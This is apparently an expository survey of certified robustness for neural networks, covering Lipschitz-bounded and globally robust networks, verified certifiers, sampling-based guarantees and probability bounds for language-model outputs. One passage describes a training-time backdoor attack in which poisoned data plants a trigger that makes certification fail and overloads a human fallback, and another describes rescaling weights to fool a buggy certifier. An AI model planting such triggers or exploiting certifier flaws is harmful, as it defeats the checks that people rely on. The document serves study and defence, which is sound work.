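The exact constant of a larger network is usually unknown, so most methods multiply the constants of the layers to get an upper bound. In the small network, a change of ε in each input can move a hidden unit by 2ε, and the output adds two such units, so the product is 2 × 2 = 4. With this bound, the certified radius at (0.8, 0.5) falls to 0.15. The product is too high because the two hidden units cannot both rise by 2ε at once. The sum unit rises by that much only when x₂ rises, while the difference unit does so only when x₂ falls.

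One global constant gives a local certificate at every input with a nonzero margin, including unseen inputs, and each certificate requires only one run of the network.

### Abstaining near the boundary

On the decision boundary the margin is zero and no certificate exists. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, deal with this by giving the network an extra output that means "not robust here". Let j be the class with the highest score, yᵢ the score of class i, and Kᵢ the Lipschitz constant of that score. The extra output is

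y⊥ = the largest value of yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ε over all classes i other than j

This allows for the worst case, in which a rival's score rises and the leader's falls, each as fast as it can. If y⊥ is at least as high as the leader's score, the network abstains. In the small network, "reject" always scores 1 and so has a constant of 0, while f has a constant of 2. At radius 0.1 the network abstains where f lies between 0.8 and 1.2, the same 28% of the unit square that had no guarantee earlier.

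Leino and colleagues call a network globally robust at radius ε if any two inputs within ε of each other get the same answer whenever both get one. They prove that checking each input at half the radius is enough. Suppose x and y are at most ε apart and the network answers both. Their midpoint is within ε/2 of each, so the checks at x and y guarantee that the original network gives the midpoint the same class as both inputs, and the two answers must agree. In the small network, the half-radius check cuts the abstention band roughly in half.

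Abstention avoids the boundary problem because a chain of small steps from an accepted input to a rejected one has to pass through a band where the network abstains, which is too wide to cross in one step. However, a network that always abstained would also satisfy the definition, so the guarantee means little without the network's accuracy and abstention rate.

Training needs no special procedure. The extra output is never the correct label, so training penalizes the network for every example it gets wrong or can't certify, which discourages unnecessary steepness. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the upper bound on the constant was over ten million. For the network Leino and colleagues trained, the bound was 15.8, and they showed that the true value was at least 11.0.

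In the table, distances are straight-line distances, as in most of this literature.

| Images and radius | Ordinary network: correct | Globally robust network: correct | Globally robust network: certified and correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.3 | 99.2% | 99.0% | 95.7% |
| Digits, 1.58 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | 85.7% | 77.0% | 58.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 36/255 | 35.9% | 35.5% | 22.4% |

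Certifying the whole CIFAR-10 test set took 0.4 seconds, compared with about ten hours for randomized smoothing, which certified 64.2%.

These figures imply an abstention rate on CIFAR-10 between 18.6% and 41.6%, depending on how many wrong answers also passed the check. Murray gives certification rates for simpler networks trained in the same way, so their abstention rates are known exactly. In exact arithmetic, these networks abstain on 4% of digits, 16% of clothing images and 54% of CIFAR-10 images. About 22% of the certified answers on CIFAR-10 were wrong.

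### Layers that preserve distance

The product of the layer constants can be tight. Under straight-line distance, the first layer of the small network stretches every change by exactly √2, because its matrix is a multiple of an orthogonal matrix, which preserves all lengths. The output layer can also stretch a change by √2, so the product is 2, which is the true constant. Designers of Lipschitz-constrained networks therefore try to keep every weight matrix orthogonal or nearly so.

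*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to do this. Training can penalise departures from orthogonality, which keeps the matrices only approximately orthogonal. The network can store unconstrained numbers and use a formula to convert them into a suitable matrix. Or the training algorithm can start from an orthogonal matrix and take only steps that keep it orthogonal.

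The activation function also affects how tight the bound is. Writing |z| with ReLUs, as max(0, z) + max(0, −z), takes two layers with constants of √2 each, so the bound is 2 although the true constant is 1. Many of these networks therefore replace the ReLU with a function that sorts pairs of values or takes absolute values, since neither loosens the bound.

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) combine orthogonal training steps with absolute values. They also prove that a convolution acting on a single channel of an image can preserve all distances only if it just shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. Their network therefore uses plain shifts to mix information between neighbouring positions. These operations need little computation, which made it possible to train networks of up to two billion parameters.

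The table compares their best networks with BRONet, the leading design of 2025. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Images and radius | BRONet: correct | BRONet: certified and correct | LipNeXt: correct | LipNeXt: certified and correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | 87.2% | 78.3% | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 108/255 | 87.2% | 54.5% | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100, 36/255 | 61.6% | 49.1% | 63.6% | 55.2% |
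| TinyImageNet, 36/255 | 41.2% | 29.0% | 45.5% | 35.0% |
| ImageNet, 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, 1 | – | – | 41.0% | 22.4% |

On ImageNet at the smaller radius, LipNeXt's certified accuracy is only half a percentage point higher than BRONet's, although LipNeXt has more than 20 times as many parameters. In this test, BRONet was trained on extra images from a generative model and LipNeXt was not. Without those images, BRONet's certified accuracy was 37.6%.

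These networks are far larger than those that search-based verifiers have proved globally robust, which have at most a few thousand units. However, the certified radii are small. A perturbation with a Euclidean length of 36/255, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each colour value by less than 1/255.

### Accuracy, loose bounds and forced abstention

Limiting a network's steepness lowers its accuracy, and the loss grows with the radius. Hu and colleagues trained separate ImageNet networks for the two radii. The one for radius 1 classified 41.0% of unaltered images correctly, against 57.0% for the other. Making the network larger doesn't by itself remove the trade-off. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, going from 64 to 256 million parameters raised accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at radius 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. More data helps, but slowly. Brau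 and colleagues cite a finding that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy.

The constraint also restricts the architecture. Standard attention layers multiply parts of their input together, so there is no upper limit on how sharply their output can change with the input. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

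Even after constrained training, the global constant can be too high for many inputs. On Murray's CIFAR-10 network, the check certified 46.1% of test images and attacks showed that at least 33.4% were not robust. The other 20.5% may include many robust images that a tighter bound could certify.

Leino and colleagues prove that using a global constant need not, in principle, reduce what can be certified. If constants computed separately around each input certify a finite set of inputs, some other function gives those inputs the same answers and certifies them all with a single global constant. This function's output grows steadily with distance from the decision boundary. The theorem doesn't show that training will find such a function.

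An attacker can still make a globally robust network abstain on an input it would otherwise answer, because the definition of global robustness counts an abstention as compatible with any answer. With the check set to radius 0.1, the small network abstains on 28% of the square without any attack. An attacker who can change each input by 0.1 can force it to abstain on another 24%, where f lies between 0.6 and 0.8 or between 1.2 and 1.4. For the network to keep answering under attack, an input needs roughly twice the margin that a certificate requires.

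*Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) studies an attack that begins during training. The attacker either supplies a network that contains a hidden flaw or adds a few examples to someone else's training data. The network then behaves normally until a chosen pattern, such as a sticker on a traffic sign, appears in the input. The pattern makes certification fail, so the case goes to the fallback system, which may be a human operator with limited time.

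With 1% of the training data poisoned, the attack reduced the share of certified inputs by up to 95 percentage points. Existing defences against hidden triggers had little or no effect. The remaining certificates are still valid, so the attack causes a denial of service without creating false guarantees. Lorenz and colleagues focused on certifiers that compute bounds for each input. A trigger can't change a global Lipschitz constant, but it could still prevent certification by lowering the margin.

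### A certifier with verified code

A program can contain errors even when the theorem behind it is correct. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three exploitable flaws in the software that Leino and colleagues released.

The most striking failure involved networks with very small weights. Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary digit network and repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer while doubling those in the last. These changes cancel, so the network behaved essentially the same, but the software eventually computed a sensitivity constant that was far too small. It reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at radius 1.58, yet the researchers found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images.

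A second bug certified, at any radius, every input whose output scores were all equal, although such an input lies on the decision boundary. The third bug came from rounding, which could turn a tiny constant into zero.

The method for calculating layer constants was also unsafe by design, because it approaches the true value from below. Stopping early gives a constant that is too small and a radius that is too large. Tobler and colleagues instead used Gram iteration, which approaches from above. Its first bound is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, which is never less than the layer's constant. Replacing the matrix W with WᵀW squares the true constant, so the square root of the new bound is a tighter bound on the original constant. For the first layer of the small network, the successive bounds are 2, 1.68, 1.54 and 1.48, and the true value is √2 (about 1.41).

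The certifier is written in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks code against a formal specification. The proof shows that if the program certifies an output at radius ε, every input that produces this output is robust at ε. The proof covers both the code that computes the constants and the code that checks each answer. The program uses exact fractions, so its own calculations involve no rounding.

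The proof still relies on Dafny being correct, and also assumes that the network computes exactly. Deployed networks don't, which is why Murray could later refute some of this certifier's answers.

### Certificates that allow for rounding

A larger constant can't solve the rounding problem. Rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so a network in floating-point arithmetic has no useful Lipschitz constant. Murray keeps the constant L of the exact margin and adds separate allowances for rounding. The new check requires

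computed margin at x > Lε + E₁ + E₂

E₁ bounds the rounding error in the margin at x, and E₂ bounds it at every other input in the perturbation ball. The argument goes from the computed margin at x to the exact margin at x, then to the exact margin at a nearby input, and finally to the computed margin at that input. The method also checks that no number in the calculation can become too large for its format.

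In tests, the new certifier rejected every false certificate that Murray had found with the old one, and it certified nothing on the networks whose weights he had tampered with. The table shows the effect on untampered networks. Murray can recover some of the loss before deployment by also running the network at higher precision and measuring the actual rounding error.

| Dataset | Radius | Certified accuracy, exact arithmetic | With rounding | With rounding and measurements | Abstention with rounding |
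|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% | 4.5% |
| Clothing | 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% | 17.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% | 81.1% |
| Particle physics | 0.1 | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% | 23.2% |
| Characters, 62 classes | 0.3 | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% | 15.0% |
| Characters, 47 classes | 0.3 | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% | 25.9% |

The loss on CIFAR-10 is large because the allowance for rounding grows with the size of the input, and CIFAR-10 images are large compared with the radius. The size of the network isn't the cause, since the 62-class character network has the same architecture. Each check took 2 to 16 milliseconds on a laptop, and computing the layer constants for CIFAR-10 took 20 seconds instead of tens of hours.

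Murray proved the theory in Rocq, a proof assistant, but the certifier that produced these results is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. Tobler and colleagues have verified code, but their proof is about an idealised network. Murray tested the Python program against the verified one, and its exact-arithmetic part gave identical results on three networks. Users must also trust that the hardware follows the standard rounding rules, which some specialised processors don't.

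Murray's method certifies nothing at 16-bit precision. Hu and colleagues train LipNeXt in a 16-bit format to save computation, and Brau and colleagues warn that whether LipNeXt's Lipschitz constant is valid then depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

### Several properties in one framework

A Lipschitz constant limits change equally in every direction. *SMiLE* (Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi, 2025) enforces a wider range of relational properties, which limit how two outputs may differ when their inputs differ by amounts within given limits. Global robustness, individual fairness and monotonicity all have this form.

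Their network has a large main part and two much simpler models that set lower and upper limits on the main part's output. Values outside these limits are clipped to the nearest limit. To prove a property, a solver searches for two inputs that could violate it, assuming the main part can produce any values between the limits. If no such pair exists, the property holds however the main part behaves.

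Suppose the output must not change by more than 0.5 when a single input x changes by 0.1, and the output always lies between 2x and 2x + 0.3. The output changes most if it goes from the lower limit at x to the upper limit at x + 0.1. That change is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, so the property holds.

During training, the solver repeatedly searches for violations, and the training algorithm penalises any the solver finds. A final phase adjusts the simple models and the output layer until the solver proves that no violation remains. This succeeded for all the networks that Francobaldi and colleagues report, which were tested for monotonicity on nine artificial functions, global robustness on digits, and fairness on three datasets. On the fairness datasets, accuracy was higher than with Khedr and Shoukry's penalty, and fairness was generally at least as good. However, the fairness guarantee limits the change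 in score without eliminating it, so a decision near the threshold can still depend on race.

The robustness results were weaker. The task was to tell zeros from other digits, and when each pixel could change by 0.1, certified accuracy averaged 90.57%. CROWN-IBP, a training method that certifies each image separately, averaged 99.0%. Only about one digit in ten is a zero, so a network that always answered "not zero" would have a certified accuracy of about 90%. Classifying and checking 1,000 images was faster, however, taking 0.03 seconds compared with 11.2 for CROWN-IBP.

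The design limits how much the main network can contribute. The property also applies to two identical inputs, and the solver allows any value between the limits for each of them. A proof therefore requires the gap between the limits, measured at the output, to be no larger than the permitted change. In the digit test both simple models were linear, so the score could never differ from a linear function of the pixels by more than the permitted change. For monotonicity the permitted fall is zero, so there can be no gap, and a simple model alone determines the output.

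## Estimates from samples of local certificates

Building a limit on sensitivity into a network requires special training, and the tools that prove global robustness after training handle at most a few thousand units. For an ordinary network with millions of parameters, researchers can instead draw inputs at random, test each for local robustness, and estimate how often a new input would fail. The result is a claim about most inputs drawn from some distribution. Wang and colleagues considered such estimates insufficient for safety verification because no sample covers every input.

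The simplest case is a sample without failures. If a new input fails the test with probability p, the chance that n independent inputs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). If p were ln(1/δ)/n or more, this chance would be at most δ. A tester who sees n passes can therefore conclude, with confidence 1 − δ, that

p < ln(1/δ)/n

If all 3,000 sampled inputs pass, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1% at 95% confidence, which still allows about 1,000 failures in a million uses. A failure here means that the input lacks local robustness at the chosen radius, so the answer changes only if something perturbs the input in the right way. A single failure among the 3,000 raises the bound to about 0.16%.

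### One sample for every threshold

This bound covers one radius and one confidence threshold, both chosen before sampling. *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025) covers every combination of radius and threshold with a single sample, so a tester can choose both after seeing the data.

They reduce each input to two numbers, its robustness radius and the network's confidence, which makes it a point in a plane. For a radius ρ and a threshold κ, the counterexamples are the inputs with a radius below ρ and a confidence of at least κ, which lie in a corner-shaped region of the plane. On the small example network, with the margin in place of confidence, every input has a radius of at least half its margin, so the region for ρ = 0.1 and κ = 0.2 is empty.

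A sample is an ε-net if it includes at least one point from every corner region that has probability ε or more. Any region that an ε-net misses must then have a probability below ε. To see how large the sample must be, imagine drawing a second sample of the same size s:

1. A region with probability ε or more almost certainly catches at least εs/2 points of the second sample.
2. If it catches none of the first sample, all its points landed in the second. When the two samples are shuffled together, each point has about an even chance of doing so, which makes the overall chance at most 2^(−εs/2).
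3. There are infinitely many corner regions, but they can pick out at most (2s)² different groups from 2s points.

The chance that the first sample misses some region of probability ε or more is therefore at most about (2s)² · 2^(−εs/2). For ε = 0.001 and s = 79,800, this is 2.5%. The bound does not depend on the number of pixels, classes or units, because the plane has two dimensions for every network. For a single combination of radius and threshold fixed in advance, only about 3,700 inputs would be enough for the same confidence.

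A small probability of counterexamples means little if the network is hardly ever that confident. Blohm and colleagues therefore also require that at least a share p_min of inputs exceed the threshold. Their theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for every radius ρ and every threshold κ up to a maximum:

no counterexample in the sample ⇒ Pr(radius < ρ | confidence ≥ κ) < ε/p_min

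If ε = 0.001 and at least 10% of inputs are above the threshold, fewer than 0.001/0.1 = 1% of confident inputs lack the stated radius. Because the 10% is also an estimate, slightly more than 10% of the sampled inputs (about 8,700 of 79,800) must exceed the threshold. This estimate adds another 2.5% to the error probability, bringing δ to 5%.

The sample also yields a curve that gives, for each confidence level, the smallest radius among sampled inputs with at least that confidence. A user can read off a radius for a new input from its confidence, without running a verifier. The chance that a new input's true radius lies below the curve is less than ε times the number of steps in the curve.

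### Results on unseen images

Blohm and colleagues tested 40 networks in 230 runs. Half the networks had ordinary training and half had adversarial training, which uses attacks to make a network more robust. The researchers measured each radius either with auto_LiRPA, a sound but incomplete verifier that uses linear bounds, or with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes many small steps towards a wrong answer. A run counted as consistent if both the conditional bound and the bound for the whole curve held on 10,000 unseen test images.

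| Images | Network and parameters | Training | Test | Guaranteed failure rate | Worst rate on test images | Consistent runs | Minutes per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Fully connected, 39,000 | Ordinary | Verifier | 5% | 0% | 25 of 25 | 8 |
| Digits | Fully connected, 39,000 | Adversarial | Verifier | 5% | 0.13% | 25 of 25 | 8 |
| Digits | Convolutional, 1.7 million | Ordinary | Verifier | 5% | 0% | 15 of 15 | 245 |
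| Digits | Convolutional, 1.7 million | Adversarial | Verifier | 5% | 0.34% | 13 of 15 | 246 |
| Digits | Fully connected, 39,000 | Ordinary | Attack | 1% | 0.02% | 25 of 25 | 0.2 |
| Digits | Fully connected, 39,000 | Adversarial | Attack | 1% | 1.65% | 19 of 25 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet20, 272,000 | Ordinary | Attack | 1% | 0.14% | 17 of 25 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet20, 272,000 | Adversarial | Attack | 1% | 0.15% | 25 of 25 | 133 |
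| CIFAR-10 | VGG11, 9.5 million | Ordinary | Attack | 1% | 0% | 25 of 25 | 39 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG11, 9.5 million | Adversarial | Attack | 1% | 1.70% | 22 of 25 | 308 |

The method handled a network of 9.5 million parameters on a desktop computer, and most violations were slight. But 19 of the 230 runs (8%) were inconsistent, although the theorem allows only 1%. Blohm and colleagues suspect that some of the samples didn't match the test images, since five of the six inconsistent runs on the small digit network used the same split of the data. Leaving out the two settings with this kind of problem reduces the rate to 5 in 180, but that means excluding them after seeing the results. Chance also contributes, because only about 100 test images are among the most confident 1%, so two failures there are enough to exceed the bound.

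The researchers' sampling method suggests a larger problem. Each attack run needed 989,534 images, which Blohm and colleagues produced by adding random noise to images they had held back from training. CIFAR-10 had 10,000 such images, so each appeared in about 99 noisy versions. These versions show what happens near that image but add no new subjects. By the same formula, 10,000 independent images would support an ε of only about 0.7%, compared with the 0.01% they used. Dividing 0.7% by their p_min of 1% gives a failure bound of roughly 70%.

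### Attacks and verifiers as local tests

The theorem holds for any local test, but the test determines what "radius" means. With a sound verifier, the statistical guarantee is about real robustness. An attack gives the distance to the nearest adversarial example it found, and a closer one may exist. With PGD, the 1% guarantee therefore means only that the same attack, run with the same settings, will seldom succeed on a new confident input.

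Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, add that testing networks with attacks can rank them wrongly. A network trained against one attack may look more robust than another network when tested with that attack, even if other attacks fool both just as easily.

A randomised test with a known error rate is less of a problem. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) combines linear bounds with sampling to get tighter local results that hold with at least 99% confidence. If such a test wrongly passes any given non-robust input at most 1% of the time, the tester can divide the zero-failure bound by 0.99, which raises it from 0.1% to 0.101%. An attack that misses half of all non-robust inputs would double the bound, but nobody knows an attack's miss rate on a new network.

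### Rare failures among meaningful inputs

Blohm and colleagues count an input as a failure if even one adversarial example lies within the radius. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* uses a weaker standard, under which an input passes at threshold t if the share of the perturbation ball that gets a different answer is at most t. The cumulative robustness curve shows, for each t, the probability that a random input passes.

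The inputs come from a probabilistic program, which makes a series of random choices and outputs an example. The researchers used one that had learned to produce handwritten characters in 50 classes, so the estimate covers characters and not meaningless noise. *VeriFlow*, by Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, models the distribution of real data for the same reason.

Plain sampling can't measure a share as small as 10⁻¹⁵. Multi-level splitting, which *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) applied to neural networks, breaks the rare event into a chain of more likely ones:

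1. Draw 200 random inputs from the ball and rank them by margin.
2. Keep the tenth with the smallest margins. Copy them until there are 200 again, and move each copy in small random steps that never take its margin back above the cut-off.
3. Repeat until the cut-off reaches zero, where the answer changes. Each full round multiplies the estimated share by one tenth.

The small network rejects 1% of inputs in the ball of radius 0.05 around (0.549, 0.3). The tenth of inputs with the smallest margins have x₁ below 0.509, and the network rejects a tenth of those, so two rounds give 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Estimating a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ takes about 15 rounds and roughly 30,000 runs of the network.

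This is still slow for hundreds of inputs, so the ACE algorithm uses splitting on only some of them. For each of the others, it draws 200 random neighbours, fits a normal curve to their margins, and uses the share of the curve beyond zero as its prediction. It then corrects these predictions with a regression fitted to the inputs that have splitting results. The table shows the estimated share of characters that pass at each threshold, with the standard deviation over 30 repetitions in brackets.

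| Method | Characters tested | t = 10⁻⁵ | t = 10⁻¹⁰ | t = 10⁻¹⁵ | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 25 | 96.7% (4.5) | – | – | 7,357 |
| Splitting alone | 70 | 94.9% (2.7) | 87.6% (3.5) | 76.4% (4.7) | 7,262 |
| ACE, 60 with splitting | 800 | 95.0% (0.4) | 86.4% (0.9) | 73.5% (2.8) | 6,878 |

ACE's estimates vary less because it tests more characters in the same time, but they may be slightly biased. At 10⁻¹⁵, its average differs from that of splitting alone by 2.9 points, about three times what chance would explain over 30 independent repetitions.

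Even limiting the share of wrong answers to 10⁻¹⁵ guarantees much less than a local certificate, which requires a share of zero. The characters have 784 pixels, so a box whose sides are 95.7% as long as the ball's takes up only about 10⁻¹⁵ of the ball's volume. A region of wrong answers can therefore be almost as wide as the ball and still meet this threshold. An attacker who follows the network's gradients might find such a region easily.

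### Averages over a category

*gRoMA* estimates a global score for each class. It draws images of the class, perturbs each one at random, and estimates the probability that the network's output for the class changes by less than a set amount. The global score is the average of these probabilities. Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz tested a CIFAR-10 network of about 800,000 parameters with 100 images per class, and each class took under 21 minutes. The global scores ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for aeroplanes.

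A score of 99.52% could arise if every image had bad perturbations in 0.48% of its ball, in which case no image would be locally robust. The score is therefore not the percentage of images that are locally robust. *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (Levene and Harris, 2026) also studies random changes, and bounds a network's mean squared error with high probability.

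The error bound in *gRoMA* also depends on a strong assumption. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the chance of a large error in an average when every value lies in a known range. For probabilities, which range from 0 to 1, 100 images give no useful bound on the chance of an error above five percentage points. *gRoMA* instead assumes, based on a normal curve, that the values lie within five standard deviations of their mean, which brings the bound below 0.16% for every class. Without this assumption, the same result would take about 1,400 images per class. Even a valid margin of five points couldn't establish that aeroplanes are more robust than cats, since their scores differ by only 0.39 points. The aeroplane images also all showed one type of airliner, which could make that class look more uniform than it is.

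Evidence on how robustness varies between images gives limited support for fitting such curves. *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* (Bosman, Berger and colleagues) used a complete verifier to estimate the largest safe radius for many digit images on 12 networks. For 11 of the 12, the radii were consistent with a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a normal curve. Most of the adversarially trained networks in the study did not fit this pattern. A curve that fits most of a sample may also be wrong about the rarest values, which matter most for safety.

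### Independence and retraining

All these bounds require independent draws. At 30 frames per second, 3,000 frames from a car's camera cover 100 seconds of driving. If the frames show only 30 distinct scenes, and frames of the same scene always pass or fail together, the zero-failure bound rises from 0.1% to 10%.

An estimate also applies only to the network tested. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten digit classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. Their accuracies were almost identical, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. But at radius 0.007, α,β-CROWN certified an average of 54.3% of 100 test images, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points across the networks. A developer who retrains a network therefore needs a new sample, even if the accuracy stays the same.

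Le and Cao also compared each network's results on two halves of the test images. On digits the halves agreed closely, with correlations of at least 0.966. On photographs of the surface of Mars, the correlation fell as low as 0.311, so the network that looked most robust on one half might not be on the other. Small samples may explain part of this, because with 50 images in each half the sampling error can reach seven points, while the networks mostly differed by about six.

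### When the inputs change

*ProCerDCL* (2026) is a tool that uses samples to check whether compiling a network has changed its behaviour. It reports each result with the distribution and the test behind it, since a change in either can invalidate the result. Even a radius for a single input can depend on the distribution. *RRISE* (2026) trains a second network to predict the result of randomized smoothing, which avoids most of the sampling for each new input. It then uses a set of calibration inputs to turn the predictions into radii that hold with high probability. This calibration is reliable only if new inputs resemble the calibration inputs, whereas standard randomized smoothing works for an input from any source.

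Blohm and colleagues give a correction for a shifted distribution. They measure the shift by the total variation distance Λ, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event. Counterexamples may be more common in use by up to Λ, and confident inputs rarer by up to Λ, so the bound becomes

(ε + Λ)/(p_min − Λ)

The table applies this to two guarantees that both start at 1%. The second uses the settings from the attack experiments.

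| Shift Λ | ε = 0.001, p_min = 10% | ε = 0.0001, p_min = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 2.0% | 12.2% |
| 0.4% | 5.2% | 68.3% |
| 1% | 12.2% | No guarantee |
| 4% | 68.3% | No guarantee |
| 5% | No guarantee | No guarantee |

The first guarantee becomes useless at a shift of 4.95% and the second at 0.495%. If night scenes make up 5% of the images in use but none of the sample, Λ is at least 5% and both guarantees are useless. A larger sample lowers ε but doesn't affect Λ.

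Total variation can also exaggerate harmless changes. If a new camera makes every image slightly brighter, few of the new images may have been possible under the old distribution, and Λ can be close to 1. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) instead measures how far the inputs move, but its bound requires a certified limit on the network's sensitivity. Without that limit, a tiny movement can change every decision, as when all inputs to the small network move from (0.501, 0.2) to (0.499, 0.2) and its output changes from "accept" to "reject".

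Local certificates provide some protection against such movements. If an input is robust at radius 0.05, any input within 0.02 of it gets the same answer and is robust at radius 0.03, because the ball of radius 0.03 around the new input lies inside the ball of radius 0.05 around the old one. So if at least 99.9% of the old inputs are robust at 0.05, and no input moves by more than 0.02, at least 99.9% of the new inputs are robust at 0.03. This argument covers a slightly brighter camera but not the night scenes.

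When the distribution is known exactly, a verifier can remove the sampling error. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses samples only to find where safe inputs border on unsafe ones, then divides the input space into regions and proves some of them safe and others unsafe. Suppose the inputs to the small network are uniform over the square. If a verifier proves that the network accepts whenever x₁ exceeds 0.5, which is half the square, and rejects whenever both inputs are at most 0.5, which is a quarter, then the probability of acceptance must lie between 50% and 75%. The true value is 62.5%, and smaller regions would narrow the range.

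### Inputs chosen by an attacker

*Robustness of Neural Networks* (Mangal, 2019) justifies probabilistic robustness on the grounds that real-world inputs come from distributions that no adversary controls. This can be true for a sensor on a remote machine, but not for a spam filter or a public website. A sample of local certificates accounts for an attacker who alters a randomly drawn input, since each certificate covers every change within its radius, but not for one who also chooses which input to alter. If 0.1% of ordinary inputs aren't robust, an attacker who runs the tester's own check on 3,000 ordinary inputs drawn at random has a 95% chance of finding one that isn't robust.

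## Certificates for language models

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every possible next token. A program draws one token from these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats this with the longer text until it draws a special token that ends the response. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

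The definition of local robustness used for image classifiers fits language models badly. Text has no equivalent of a barely visible change to a pixel, because replacing one token gives a different sentence. The same prompt can also produce different responses on different runs, whereas an image classifier assigns each image a fixed class. Nor is it obvious when two responses count as the same answer, since they can give the same advice with hardly a word in common, or opposite advice while differing only in the word "not".

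### Perturbation balls made of text

A list of permitted word substitutions can replace the perturbation ball. If each word in a 20-word sentence has five synonyms, the sentence has 6²⁰ versions, or about 4 × 10¹⁵. Running the network on every version would prove robustness to these substitutions, but it would take far too long. A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so a verifier can instead draw a box around the embeddings of a word and its synonyms. It then computes bounds layer by layer, as it would for an image. The box is an over-approximation, because most points in it are not the embedding of any word.

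Another option is to measure distance between embeddings directly and certify everything within a radius. This brings back the mismatch between distance and meaning, since the radius may exclude a harmless rewording and include a harmful one. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, deals with this by listing paraphrases of each text in advance and bounding how far the embedding moves across that list. A separate check tests whether edits that change the meaning move the embedding further than the paraphrases do. On a question-answering dataset, this check succeeded for 20–30% of short adversarial queries and 98–100% of long paragraphs. The certificate doesn't cover paraphrases missing from the list, and a person or another model has to decide which texts mean the same.

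Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) report in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* that most certificates against altered text apply to classifiers. They mention one defence, by Kumar and colleagues, that covers a small number of changed tokens around a given prompt. Like an image certificate, it is local, so it does not cover entirely new prompts written by an attacker. In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) dismiss word-list perturbations as "toy specifications" for systems that the public can ask anything.

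Researchers who want guarantees about generated text therefore now mostly choose a requirement that a program can check on a single response, such as "contains no address from this list", instead of comparing answers. They then bound the probability that a response meets the requirement. The checking program is called an oracle.

### Bounds for one prompt

For a fixed prompt, let μ(s) be the probability that the model produces the response s. The probability of meeting the requirement is

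P = sum of μ(s) over all responses s that the oracle accepts

The number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length, so nobody can compute this sum directly. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, compute a lower and an upper limit on P by exploring the most likely responses first:

1. Start with the empty text, which has probability 1 and is unresolved.
2. Pick the unresolved text with the highest probability.
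3. If the text is unfinished, run the model once and replace the text with all its one-token continuations. If it is finished, ask the oracle to accept or reject it.
4. Repeat until no unresolved text has a probability above a chosen tolerance, or until the budget of model runs is used up.

The lower bound on P is the total probability of the accepted responses found so far, and the upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of the rejected ones. Both bounds are valid whenever the search stops, because the probabilities of an unfinished text's continuations sum to the probability of that text.

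Wadhwa and colleagues illustrate this with a model asked for a command that lists some files. The oracle rejects commands that delete files, change permissions or touch the password file. With a tolerance of 0.08, BEAVER runs the model eight times and finds three acceptable commands, with probabilities of 0.30, 0.18 and 0.10, and one forbidden command, with a probability of 0.09. P therefore lies between 0.58 and 0.91. The remaining 0.33 belongs to texts that are too unlikely to explore individually.

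If nothing the model adds later can undo a violation, BEAVER can reject an unfinished text at once. In the example, the forbidden command names have probabilities of 0.12 and 0.05, so the upper limit falls to 0.83 after only five model runs.

No search order that resolves everything above the tolerance can expand fewer unfinished texts than BEAVER's. A text can never be more likely than its own beginning, so any such order must expand every unfinished text above the tolerance, and BEAVER expands only those. BEAVER's order is not the best for classifying prompts, however. In one comparison, a rule that favoured branches where violations had already turned up settled 178 of 300 prompts, compared with 157 for BEAVER, but needed 30% more model runs.

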